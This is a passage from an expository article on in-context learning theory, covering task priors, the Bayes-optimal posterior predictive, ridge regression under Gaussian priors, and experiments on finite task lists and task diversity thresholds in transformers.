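# Task priors in in-context learning theory and the tasks implicit in web-text pretraining

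## What do theorists mean by a task and a prior over tasks?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers pretrain it by running it over a very large corpus, much of it text from the web, and adjusting its weights (its internal numerical settings) so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probability. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) put the training data of a modern model at tens of trillions of words. The procedure does not specify translation, arithmetic or any other job that people later give the model.

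After pretraining, a language model can pick up a new pattern from its prompt, the text that a user supplies, without any change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this *in-context learning* in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3. In their "few-shot" setting, the prompt typically held 10 to 100 worked examples of a task, followed by one unfinished example for the model to complete.

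*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a prompt with three lines: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish", although the word "nationality" doesn't appear in the prompt. In ordinary prose the third line could just as well continue with "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw", but the first two lines make a nationality the likely continuation.

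Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns such a task from scratch from the prompt or recognizes one from training. Much of the later theory treats the question as one of statistical inference, where the prompt is evidence about a hidden variable and a good prediction has to account for every value that variable might have.

### Tasks as hidden variables

A task is the hidden rule or source that generates a sequence, which a reader of the sequence must infer. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a probability distribution over token sequences, $P(x_{1:N}\mid\tau)$, where $x_{1:N}$ are the $N$ tokens and $\tau$ is the set of parameters that single out one task. The paper's simplest example is a biased coin, where the tokens are heads and tails and $\tau$ is the probability of heads.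 Someone who knew $\tau$ could learn nothing more about the coin from watching the flips, but the reader has to infer $\tau$ from them.

Other papers define a task more narrowly. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a distribution over input-output pairs, and the examples in a prompt are independent draws from that distribution. Theorists most often study the special case of linear regression. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024), each input $x_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers and each output is $y_i=\langle x_i,w\rangle+\epsilon_i$, a weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise. The task is the set of weights $w$, which stays the same within a prompt and changes between prompts.

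Xie and colleagues put the hidden variable at the level of the whole document. Their "concept" might be the conventions of a short wiki biography, which tends to move from name to nationality to occupation. The user of the Curie prompt wants only the mapping from names to nationalities, which is one part of that hidden variable. Theorists call both the document-level concept and the narrower mapping a "task", and a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

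Lu and colleagues call $w$ a "task vector", but Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, use the same name for a direction in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it processes a prompt. They took a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", recorded the activations at the last arrow partway through the network, and inserted them into a run that had no examples. Over 18 tasks, this kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting, compared with 10–20% for the same models without examples. The model computes that vector, whereas $w$ is part of the process that generated the data, and a model could solve regression problems without any activation that resembles $w$. "Regression weight vector" is therefore a safer name for $w$. *Learning without training* (2025) traces the term "task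 vector" to earlier work on differences between the weights of a pretrained and a fine-tuned model.

### From prior to prediction

Any finite set of examples fits many rules that give different answers for the next case, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, so any prediction depends on which rules are assumed likely beforehand. The *task prior* $p(\tau)$ is the probability of each task before any of the sequence has appeared. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) lists "pretraining prior" and "pretraining task prior" among its other names, and Liu and colleagues call it a "meta-distribution".

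Three further quantities follow from it. Write $x_{<n}$ for the tokens before position $n$. The *likelihood* $P(x_{<n}\mid\tau)$ is the probability that task $\tau$ would have produced those tokens. The *posterior* is the probability of each task once the tokens are in view, and Bayes' rule obtains it by multiplying prior and likelihood and rescaling so that the total is one:

$$p(\tau\mid x_{<n})=\frac{p(\tau)\,P(x_{<n}\mid\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}p(\tau')\,P(x_{<n}\mid\tau')}.$$

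The *posterior predictive* is the resulting forecast. It averages the predictions of all the tasks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

$$p(x_n\mid x_{<n})=\sum_{\tau}P(x_n\mid x_{<n},\tau)\;p(\tau\mid x_{<n}).$$

When $\tau$ varies continuously, integrals replace the sums.

Two of Genewein and colleagues' coin priors illustrate how the choice of prior affects forecasts. Under the first, the coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. After one head, the posterior probability of the 80% coin is 0.8, so the forecast for another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Under the second, every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the forecast after $k$ heads in $n$ flips is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which gives 0.67 after one head. The forecasts are nearly equal at this point, but after ten heads in a row the first is about 0.80 and the second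 is 0.92. The first can't exceed 0.80 because neither of its coins lands heads more often than that.

Evidence in a prompt can shift weight among the tasks in the prior but cannot add new ones, because a task with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability. Evidence also cannot always produce a desired mixture of tasks. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on flips of coins of every bias, then looked for a prefix (inputs added at the start of the sequence) that would adapt them to a new situation. They found prefixes that gave optimal predictions for a single coin with bias 0.2, but none for an even mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, even when they allowed arbitrary vectors in place of tokens. A sequence of flips narrows the posterior around one bias and cannot split it into two peaks.

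### Why next-token training leads to the posterior predictive

The link between language models and Bayes' rule comes from the training loss, not from explicit programming. The argument for this is older than GPT-3. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets it out for networks with memory trained on many tasks, and *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) gives a compact proof.

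Suppose that a generator produces each training sequence by drawing a task from $p(\tau)$, drawing the sequence from that task, and discarding the task's label. The overall probability of a sequence is then a mixture over tasks:

$$\xi(x_{1:N})=\sum_\tau p(\tau)\,P(x_{1:N}\mid\tau).$$

A model $\pi$ reads the sequence from left to right and gives a probability to each token. Its log loss is the sum of $-\log\pi(x_n\mid x_{<n})$ over all positions. A token adds one bit to the loss if the model gave it probability 1/2, and nearly seven bits if the model gave it 1/100. The conditional probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole sequence, so the total loss is $-\log\pi(x_{1:N})$.

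Now compare the model's expected loss with the loss of a predictor that uses the true mixture $\xi$. The difference is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log\pi(x_{1:N})]-\mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log\xi(x_{1:N})]=\sum_{x}\xi(x)\log\frac{\xi(x)}{\pi(x)}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $x$ runs over whole sequences. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. The reason is that $\log z\le z-1$ for every positive $z$, with equality only at $z=1$. Putting $z=\pi(x)/\xi(x)$ and averaging over $\xi$ gives $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le\sum_x\pi(x)-1\le 0$. The divergence vanishes only if $\pi$ and $\xi$ agree on every sequence, so the mixture itself is the one predictor with the lowest expected loss.

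It remains to see what the mixture predicts at each step. The definition of conditional probability gives

$$\xi(x_n\mid x_{<n})=\frac{\xi(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{<n})}=\frac{\sum_\tau p(\tau)P(x_{<n}\mid\tau)\,P(x_n\mid x_{<n},\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}p(\tau')P(x_{<n}\mid\tau')},$$

and the right-hand side is the posterior predictive. Theorists call a predictor with this property *Bayes-optimal* for the prior: no other has a lower expected loss when tasks really come from $p(\tau)$. (Regression papers usually train on squared error instead. The optimum is then the posterior mean of the output, by a similar argument.)

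The coin example shows why a model does not need to perform explicit inference. Suppose there are 100 sequences, 50 from each coin. Of the 50 from the 80% coin, 40 start with a head, and 32 of those have a head on the second flip. Of the 50 from the 20% coin, 10 start with a head, and 2 of those have a head on the second flip. So of the 50 sequences that start with a head, 34, or 68%, have another head next. A model that only matches this frequency outputs the Bayesian answer without representing coins or priors. Zhao describes the general case as "amortized" inference, in which the network learns a rule once, during pretraining, and then applies it in a single pass.

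Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, derive the same optimum at each position without assuming tasks. For any distribution of training sequences, expected loss is lowest when the model's conditional probabilities equal the data's. This result is very general, but that generality limits what we can learn about tasks from it, because the loss determines $\xi$ but not how to divide $\xi$ into components. The mathematics would be the same if we treated the entire web as a single task. A division into tasks is useful only if it is simple enough to let us make predictions about prompts that nobody has tried.

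When there is a definite set of tasks, the formula divides posterior weight among them. A model's in-context performance on any one task therefore depends on the whole mix of tasks it trained on, as Riechers and colleagues stress. The forecasts of 0.80 and 0.92 after ten heads are a small example.

### What the argument requires

The network must have enough capacity to represent the mixture's conditional probabilities, and optimization must find the right weights. Genewein and colleagues (2023) call these conditions "realizability" and "convergence". There must also be enough data, because the proof concerns expected loss over the mixture, which a finite corpus only approximates. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) notes that the empirical distribution minimizes log loss on a finite sample. This distribution gives the training sequences their observed proportions and every other sequence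 probability zero.

The last requirement is that test prompts come from the same mixture as the training sequences, and few-shot prompts clearly fit it poorly. Xie and colleagues observe that a wiki biography seldom jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the Curie prompt is an improbable sequence under the pretraining distribution. They prove that the most probable answer still becomes the right one as examples accumulate, provided the pretraining documents come from a family of hidden Markov models (sources that move at random between unseen states and emit a token from each). The proof mainly requires that each example add more information about the concept than is lost in the unnatural transitions between examples. The concept must also belong to the family on which the model was trained.

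That theorem assumes a model that fits the pretraining distribution exactly, and this is a heavier assumption than it looks. The divergence above splits into a sum over contexts,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_{n}\sum_{x_{<n}}\xi(x_{<n})\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\xi(\cdot\mid x_{<n})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x_{<n})\big),$$

so an error after a given context counts in proportion to how often the context occurs. A model can be badly wrong after very rare contexts and still have an almost perfect loss. Genewein and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, concede that limited capacity, limited data, poor optimization and unusual inputs may all keep large models away from the Bayesian ideal, and expect the gap to close as models improve. That seems reasonable for the first three. For unusual inputs it is much less clear, since the training loss puts so little pressure on them.

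Liu and colleagues let pretraining tasks come from one meta-distribution and test tasks from another. Their bound on the extra error then gains a term that grows with the distance between the two. Calculating that term requires knowing both distributions, and nobody knows both for a language model.

### Three different priors

Brown and colleagues connected the idea of a distribution over tasks to real language models. They noted that few-shot learning elsewhere in machine learning involves training on a broad distribution of tasks, which researchers assemble deliberately, whereas for GPT-3 that distribution is "implicit in the pre-training data". The remark has been influential, but it makes it easy to confuse three distinct things.

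The *assumed prior* is the one a theorist writes down, such as a uniform distribution over coin biases. The *corpus prior* is the distribution over tasks, if there is one, in the process that generated the training text. The *behavioural prior* is the one that would lead a Bayesian reader to make the same predictions as the trained model.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) asked several open-weight language models to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. Models without instruction training mostly gave heads a probability of 60–80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias, though example flips moved their predictions in a broadly Bayesian way. A textbook would assume a fair coin or a uniform prior, but the relevant frequency in a corpus is how often writers report heads, which need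 not match how often coins land heads. The 60–80% describes the models' behaviour, and the paper explicitly does not claim that the models are Bayesian internally. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) also relied only on behaviour to extract priors from GPT-4, and found them qualitatively similar to people's.

In some experiments the assumed prior and the corpus prior are the same by construction. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, for example, draw a new artificial language from a known distribution for every training sequence. The behavioural prior can still differ. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a finite list of regression tasks and found that, once the list was long enough, the models predicted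 as though tasks came from a continuous Gaussian distribution. The log-loss argument connects the corpus prior to the behavioural prior under the conditions above, but only the modeller's judgement connects the assumed prior to the corpus.

How much that judgement matters depends on which results follow from the convenient priors, mainly Gaussian regression weights and finite lists of tasks, and on whether web text has a task distribution at all. If it does, most of its tasks may be rare, or tasks may share parts. Examples may fit several tasks equally well, one document may contain many tasks, and the text may contain kinds of errors that the noise model omits. Which results about in-context learning would still hold in each of these cases?

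## Why do theorists draw regression tasks from a Gaussian?

Theoretical work on in-context learning usually places a Gaussian prior on regression weights. Each prompt has its own weight vector $w$, drawn from $\mathcal N(0,t^2I)$, so the $d$ weights are independent, with mean zero and variance $t^2$. The labels are again $y_i=\langle w,x_i\rangle+\epsilon_i$, now with Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$, and the model must predict one more label after $n$ examples.

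### From Gaussian tasks to ridge regression

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of $w$ by the likelihood of the labels. In logarithms,

$$\log p(w\mid\text{examples})=-\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\langle w,x_i\rangle\big)^2-\frac{1}{2t^2}\|w\|^2+\text{constant}.$$

This is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is also Gaussian, and the mean of a Gaussian is its peak. Multiplying by $-2s^2$ shows that the posterior mean minimizes

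$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\langle w,x_i\rangle\big)^2+\frac{s^2}{t^2}\|w\|^2.$$

Statisticians know this as *ridge regression*: ordinary least squares with a penalty on large weights, here of strength $s^2/t^2$. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs and $y$ the list of labels. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\hat w=\Big(X^\top X+\frac{s^2}{t^2}I\Big)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

and the best forecast for a new input $x$ under squared error is $\langle\hat w,x\rangle$.

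Suppose there is one weight, and a prompt contains four examples, all with $x=1$, whose labels average 2. Let $t^2=s^2=1$. Then $X^\top X=4$ and $X^\top y=8$, so the estimate is $8/(4+1)=1.6$. Least squares without the penalty would give 2. The prior has the same effect as a fifth example with $x=1$ and label 0. Its influence fades as real examples accumulate, and 100 examples with the same average would give 1.98.

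Theorists choose the Gaussian mainly for the closed form, since most other priors leave an integral that nobody can solve by hand. The Gaussian is also symmetric under rotation, so no direction of $w$ is more likely than another, and a theorist can pick whichever coordinates make the inputs simplest. A single number, the ratio $s^2/t^2$, then captures all the prior knowledge in the problem.

For any prior with mean zero and covariance $t^2I$, ridge regression has the lowest expected squared error among predictors that are linear in the labels. If the prior is also Gaussian, no nonlinear predictor does better. Under other priors, ridge regression can be far from the best predictor. If $w$ is either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, its mean is still 0 and its variance still 1, but the four examples above make $+1$ almost certain. The posterior mean is then just under 1, while ridge regression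 still gives 1.6.

### How many tasks must pretraining contain?

Earlier experiments had found that transformers trained on Gaussian regression tasks predict about as well as optimally tuned ridge regression. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, looked for a theoretical explanation in a much simpler network, a single layer of linear attention (attention without its usual nonlinearity). Its forecast is $\langle\Gamma X^\top y/n,\,x\rangle$, where $\Gamma$ is a $d\times d$ matrix that stays fixed after pretraining. If every pretraining prompt has $N$ examples, the best choice is

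$$\Gamma^*=\Big(\frac{N+1}{N}H+\frac{\operatorname{tr}H+s^2/t^2}{N}I\Big)^{-1},$$

where $H$ is the covariance of the inputs and $\operatorname{tr}H$ is their total variance. Ridge regression uses $X^\top X/N$, which it computes from the prompt. The network can't do that, so it uses a fixed matrix built around the average value, $H$.

After pretraining on $T$ tasks, the extra error compared with $\Gamma^*$ is at most of the order of

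$$(t^2\operatorname{tr}H+s^2)\,\frac{D_{\text{eff}}\log T}{T},$$

plus a term that shrinks exponentially. The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ roughly counts the entries of $\Gamma$ that the data can influence noticeably, and never exceeds $d^2$. If each direction of the input has half the variance of the one before, the bound becomes about $(N^2+\log^2T)/T$, apart from logarithmic factors, and $d$ drops out. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, $D_{\text{eff}}$ reaches $d^2$ and the network needs more tasks than it has parameters. The paper's conclusion that a small number of tasks is enough therefore depends heavily on the inputs.

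The formula for $\Gamma^*$ depends only on the mean and covariance of the tasks, so it holds for any prior with the same mean and covariance. The bound on the number of tasks is less robust to changes of prior because its proof also controls fourth moments, which can be infinite under a heavy-tailed prior such as a Student-t. Neither result guarantees ridge-like accuracy on prompts whose length differs from the training length. When the input variances fall off as $1/i^2$, a network trained on prompts of $N$ examples and tested on much shorter prompts of $M$ examples has an error about $\sqrt{N/M}$ times that of ridge regression.

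Linearity matters more than the exact shape of the prior. When Wu and colleagues generated labels from $\langle w,x\rangle^2$ instead of $\langle w,x\rangle$, performance fell sharply. With Gaussian inputs, $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely, and squaring gives them the same label. The products of label and input therefore average to zero, so $X^\top y$ holds no systematic information about $w$.

### When test tasks vary in other directions

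A symmetric prior leaves no room for one obvious question: what happens if users pose tasks that vary in different directions from those in pretraining? Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, gave pretraining tasks an arbitrary covariance $C_{\text{train}}$ and test tasks another, $C_{\text{test}}$. They worked with nearly the same linear attention model, in a limit where the dimension, the prompt length and the amount of pretraining data all grow together. The error is then

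$$\mathcal E=e_{\text{scalar}}+\frac1d\operatorname{tr}(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal K).$$

The first term depends on the total variance of the test tasks but not on its direction. The matrix $\mathcal K$ depends on $C_{\text{train}}$, the number of distinct pretraining tasks, the amount of pretraining data, the prompt length and the noise. It has the same principal directions as $C_{\text{train}}$ but ranks them in reverse, so directions in which pretraining tasks varied little receive the most weight. (The paper proves the reversal when pretraining data are plentiful and conjectures it otherwise.)

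A cruder measure, $\frac1d\operatorname{tr}(C_{\text{test}}C_{\text{train}}^{-1})$, behaves similarly and is easy to compute. Suppose pretraining tasks have variance 1.5 in one direction and 0.5 in the other. Test tasks with the same variances score $(1.5/1.5+0.5/0.5)/2=1$. Swapping the two test variances raises the score to 1.67. Putting all the test variance in the first direction lowers it to 0.67, which is below the score for a perfect match. Under the full formula too, for a given total variance and plentiful pretraining data, the easiest test tasks all lie along the strongest pretraining direction.

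In a two-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention, the full measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the actual error. The correlation was 0.96 for the crude measure and only 0.39 for centred kernel alignment, a general index of matrix similarity. Most of the predictive power in this experiment therefore came from comparing variances direction by direction, and the corrections for finite data added little.

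Additional pretraining tasks can raise the error if the test tasks lie in directions that pretraining neglected. When distinct tasks are scarce, pretraining on a distribution more concentrated than the test distribution can give lower error than pretraining on the test distribution itself, though this advantage fades as the number of tasks grows. This is consistent with the argument that the true mixture gives the best predictions, because that argument assumes that the network learns the mixture itself, not a small sample from it. If the pretraining prior is symmetric, these mismatches don't matter, because all test covariances with the same total variance produce the same error.

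### Tasks confined to a subspace

If many regression problems combine the same few underlying features, their weight vectors all lie in a low-dimensional subspace. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2025) studies this case by drawing weight vectors from an $r$-dimensional subspace of a $D$-dimensional space. Linear attention learned to form a rough estimate of the weight vector $w$ from the prompt and then project it onto that subspace, although the training loss has no term for the subspace. This works fully only if there are more distinct tasks than $r$, because fewer tasks cannot span the subspace. In the limit of long pretraining prompts, the error changes abruptly where the number of distinct tasks equals $r$.

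Takanami and colleagues derived formulas for the error that results from this specialization. The errors below are for noise-free labels, half as many distinct tasks as dimensions, $8D$ pretraining prompts per task, and test prompts with four examples per dimension, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. If the subspace has half the full number of dimensions, the error is 0.15 on new tasks from the subspace and 0.73 on tasks from the symmetric Gaussian. If it has a quarter, the errors are 0.08 and 0.89. The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that includes a non-rigorous step, but simulations agreed closely with the formulas. A one-layer softmax model also did better on its own family of tasks as the subspace shrank, though without the abrupt change.

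Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, instead draw tasks from several subspaces. For example, every pretraining task might lie along either the horizontal or the vertical axis of a plane. A diagonal task has probability zero under this prior, so a Bayesian learner would never infer it, whatever the evidence. Linear attention can still learn it, because its best weights depend only on the covariance of the tasks. Tasks split equally between the two axes have the same covariance, up to scale, as tasks spread evenly over the plane. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for long prompts, the error falls to the noise level for any test subspace that combines the training subspaces as the diagonal combines the two axes. Small GPT-2-style transformers behaved similarly.

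If the test subspace is tilted at angle $\theta$ away from the combined span of the training subspaces, the error exceeds the noise by $q\sin^2\theta$, where $q$ is the dimension of the span. At 30 degrees, this excess is a quarter of the variance in the noise-free labels, and longer prompts don't reduce it. So when the prior is a set of subspaces, a learner can still learn unseen tasks, but only within their span, and that learner is not the Bayes-optimal one.

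### Tasks that form clusters

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* replaces the single Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians. Each cluster of tasks has a prior weight $\pi_m$, a centre $w_m$ and a small variance $v$ around it. The posterior is again a mixture of Gaussians, so it still has a closed form. The examples now change the clusters' weights as well as moving each cluster's centre towards the data.

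Take two equally likely clusters centred at $+1$ and $-1$, with $v=0.01$ and $s^2=1$, and use the earlier prompt of four examples with $x=1$ and mean label 2. The odds in favour of the positive cluster become nearly five million to one. Its centre moves only to

$$\frac{1+0.01\times8}{1+0.01\times4}\approx1.04,$$

so the estimate is 1.04, although the labels average 2. The prompt has selected a familiar kind of task without teaching much about this particular one, and the paper calls this *task retrieval*. With 400 examples and the same average, the centre moves to $(1+8)/(1+4)=1.8$. The data now outweigh the prior, which is *task learning*.

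In the paper's model each cluster also has its own typical inputs, so a few examples can point to the wrong cluster, and the error then rises before it falls. GPT-3 showed this pattern on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Its accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. GPT-3 may have retrieved the wrong skill at first, or, as Xie and colleagues suggest, the unfamiliar prompt format may have initially lowered accuracy. These three figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

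An experiment with GPT-4 tests the mixture account more directly. The prompts contained examples of an altered form of addition. Measured against ordinary addition, GPT-4's error rate fell from 75% with no examples to 34% with two, then rose to 85% with sixteen. With sixteen examples, its error rate on the altered rule had fallen to 17%. The theory predicts this pattern when a familiar task has a high prior probability and its variants have a low one. Other priors can also have that property, so the result is stronger evidence for the two modes than for a mixture of Gaussians.

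### Tasks outside the pretraining range

A Gaussian gives every region of weight space some probability. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead trained transformers on unit-length weight vectors within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction, which form a cap on a sphere. When $\phi$ was below about 120 degrees, the networks did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above that angle, they did about equally well on the whole sphere. Label noise with variance 0.25 moved the threshold to about 135 degrees, but changing the depth of the network or the dimension of the problem did not move it.

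The Bayes-optimal predictor for a cap assigns zero probability to every task outside it, so the best it can do with such a task is to estimate one near the cap's edge. Networks trained on caps of 45 degrees or more did better than that on tasks almost opposite the cap's centre, because they had failed to learn the exact prior. Networks trained on narrow caps benefited from specialization and beat ordinary least squares on short prompts from inside the cap.

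These results limit how far the theorem about spans applies. Any cap, however narrow, contains vectors that span the whole space, so linear attention trained on it should succeed everywhere, given long enough prompts. But the deeper softmax networks that Goddard and colleagues trained needed much broader coverage.

Some networks trained on wide enough caps also handled weight vectors shorter than any in training, but longer vectors are a harder test. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers on noise-free polynomials with coefficients drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, then widened the range at test time. For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 on the original range, 0.04 on a range twice as wide, 4.3 at five times and 27 at ten times. Least squares recovers the line exactly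 on all of these ranges. Making the labels ten times as large would alone multiply squared error by 100, but the error rose about three million-fold. Networks trained on polynomials of degree two to six failed in much the same way.

Naim and colleagues give strong evidence that excellent performance on the training distribution does not show that a transformer has learned a general regression algorithm. They attribute the failure to generalize to the architecture, in which a normalization step before the output caps predictions and attention tends to concentrate on a few of the examples. Yet a network trained without the final normalization still failed on large coefficients.

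The prior offers a simpler explanation for much of the failure. A Bayesian estimator that used the training distribution as its prior and assumed a trace of noise could never estimate a coefficient above 1. Given a long prompt, it would replace any coefficient outside the training range with the nearest endpoint. For straight lines, this gives an expected squared error of $\frac43\cdot\frac{(c-1)^3}{3c}$ when the test range is $c$ times as wide as the training range. The error is 0.22 at twice the range, 5.7 at five times and 32 at ten times. The transformer did somewhat better in each case, so its failure is no worse than we would expect from the training prior.

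Under a Gaussian prior, the ideal predictor has no such barrier. In the four-example case, ridge regression would estimate a true weight of 10 as about 8, and more examples would bring the estimate closer to 10. A network trained on tasks drawn from this prior might still fail, because a weight ten standard deviations from zero would almost never occur in its training data.

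## What follows if pretraining contains a finite list of tasks?

A Gaussian prior covers every possible weight vector, but a real training set contains only finitely many tasks. The simplest prior that reflects this limit is uniform over a *finite task list* of $M$ weight vectors $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$. Each pretraining sequence uses one vector from the list, drawn with probability $1/M$.

### The best predictor for a list

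Keep the Gaussian label noise of variance $s^2$. The likelihood of the labels under task $i$ is then proportional to $\exp\big(-\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_j(y_j-\langle w^{(i)},x_j\rangle)^2\big)$. The equal prior probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule, so the posterior mean is

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad \pi_i=\frac{\exp\big(-\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\langle w^{(i)},x_j\rangle)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\big(-\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\langle w^{(l)},x_j\rangle)^2\big)},$$

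and the best forecast for a new input $x$ is again $\langle\hat w,x\rangle$. This is an average of the listed weights, in which a task counts for more the better it fits the examples.

If the list is $\{0,3\}$, the four examples from the Gaussian case (with $x=1$, labels averaging 2 and $s^2=1$) give an estimate close to 3, whereas ridge regression gave 1.6. The squared errors of a weight $w$ add up to $4(2-w)^2$ plus a constant that is the same for both tasks. The first term is 16 for $w=0$ and 4 for $w=3$, so the odds in favour of 3 are $e^{(16-4)/2}=e^6$, or about 403 to one. The estimate is therefore $3\times403/404\approx2.99$.

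If the true weight is 3, this reduces the estimate's expected squared error after four such examples to about 0.01, compared with 0.52 for ridge regression. But if the true weight is 2, more examples make the estimate worse. It moves towards 3 and stays there, because 3 is the closest weight on the list.

A transformer can compute this predictor. Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* by constructing a network that calculates each listed task's errors on the examples, squares and sums them, turns the sums into weights with a softmax, and averages the tasks' predictions with those weights. They also trained 12-layer transformers on lists of 5 and 20 tasks in 20 dimensions. The trained networks' predictions were closer to the posterior mean than to any alternative they tried, including a rule that uses only the best-fitting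 task.

### How long must the list be?

Raventós and colleagues used finite lists to find out when a transformer stops relying on the tasks it has seen. They drew a list of $M$ weight vectors once from a standard Gaussian in eight dimensions, with $M$ as high as $2^{20}$ (about a million), and picked the task for every training sequence from that list. Each sequence had up to 16 examples, with standard Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance 0.25. The main network, an eight-layer transformer, trained on 128 million sequences.

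The experiment compares the network with two reference predictors. The finite-list predictor above is optimal for the training distribution, and ridge regression is optimal for new tasks drawn from the same Gaussian as the list. With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the network matched the finite-list predictor, doing very well on listed tasks and poorly on new ones. As the list grew, the network's predictions became closer to those of ridge regression, and it did much better on new tasks than the finite-list predictor.

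That gradual change could mean that the network had too little training on each task to learn a long list. Raventós and colleagues therefore increased the number of sequences per task while keeping the list fixed. More training moved the network away from ridge regression when the list had up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, but closer to it when the list had $2^{15}$ (32,768) or more. They call the point where the direction changes the *task diversity threshold*. Even before they added training data, a network with a list of $2^{15}$ tasks had seen each task about 3,900 times.

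A rough calculation shows why even a long list of tasks is a poor guide to new ones. In eight dimensions, a new Gaussian task typically lies about 0.9 away from the nearest of $2^{15}$ listed tasks, while the weight vectors are about 2.8 long. Using the nearest listed task adds about 0.9 to the expected squared error, more than three times the noise variance, whereas ridge regression with 16 examples adds less than 0.3. Halving the distance would take about $2^8$ times as many tasks in 8 dimensions and $2^{32}$ times as many in 32. The network's threshold rose much more slowly, from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions to $2^{15}$ in 16 and $2^{16}$ in 32.

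Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because the network departs from the finite-list predictor, which is Bayes-optimal for the training distribution, and has a higher training loss as a result. They also tested whether the network was doing Bayesian inference with a blurred memory of the list. They replaced each listed task with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. With $2^{13}$ or more tasks, the network did better than this smoothed predictor.

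Insufficient training is also an unlikely explanation. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and training it on eight times as much data did not change that threshold. When the list came from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, the threshold was again between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$, and the network approached the performance of one trained on unlimited Laplace tasks. It had apparently learned the distribution behind the list rather than just defaulting to ridge regression.

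The network is "non-Bayesian" only with respect to the corpus prior, since ridge regression is exactly Bayesian for a Gaussian prior.

### A trade of loss against complexity

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain training that produces a predictor with a higher loss than necessary as a reasonable compromise for a learner that prefers simple solutions. They call the finite-list predictor "memorizing" and the predictor for the underlying distribution "generalizing". The memorizing predictor has to store the list, which for $2^{15}$ tasks in eight dimensions is 262,144 numbers, while the generalizing predictor is ridge regression, a short formula with one constant.

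In their model, a network's forecast is a weighted average of the two predictors' forecasts. The weights are posterior probabilities, which change over training. After $N$ training steps, the log odds are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorizing})}{P(\text{generalizing})}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks, and $\Delta K$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data and raising the compressed size to a power $\beta$. They fit the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the network's behaviour. Since $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, evidence for memorizing grows more slowly than training time.

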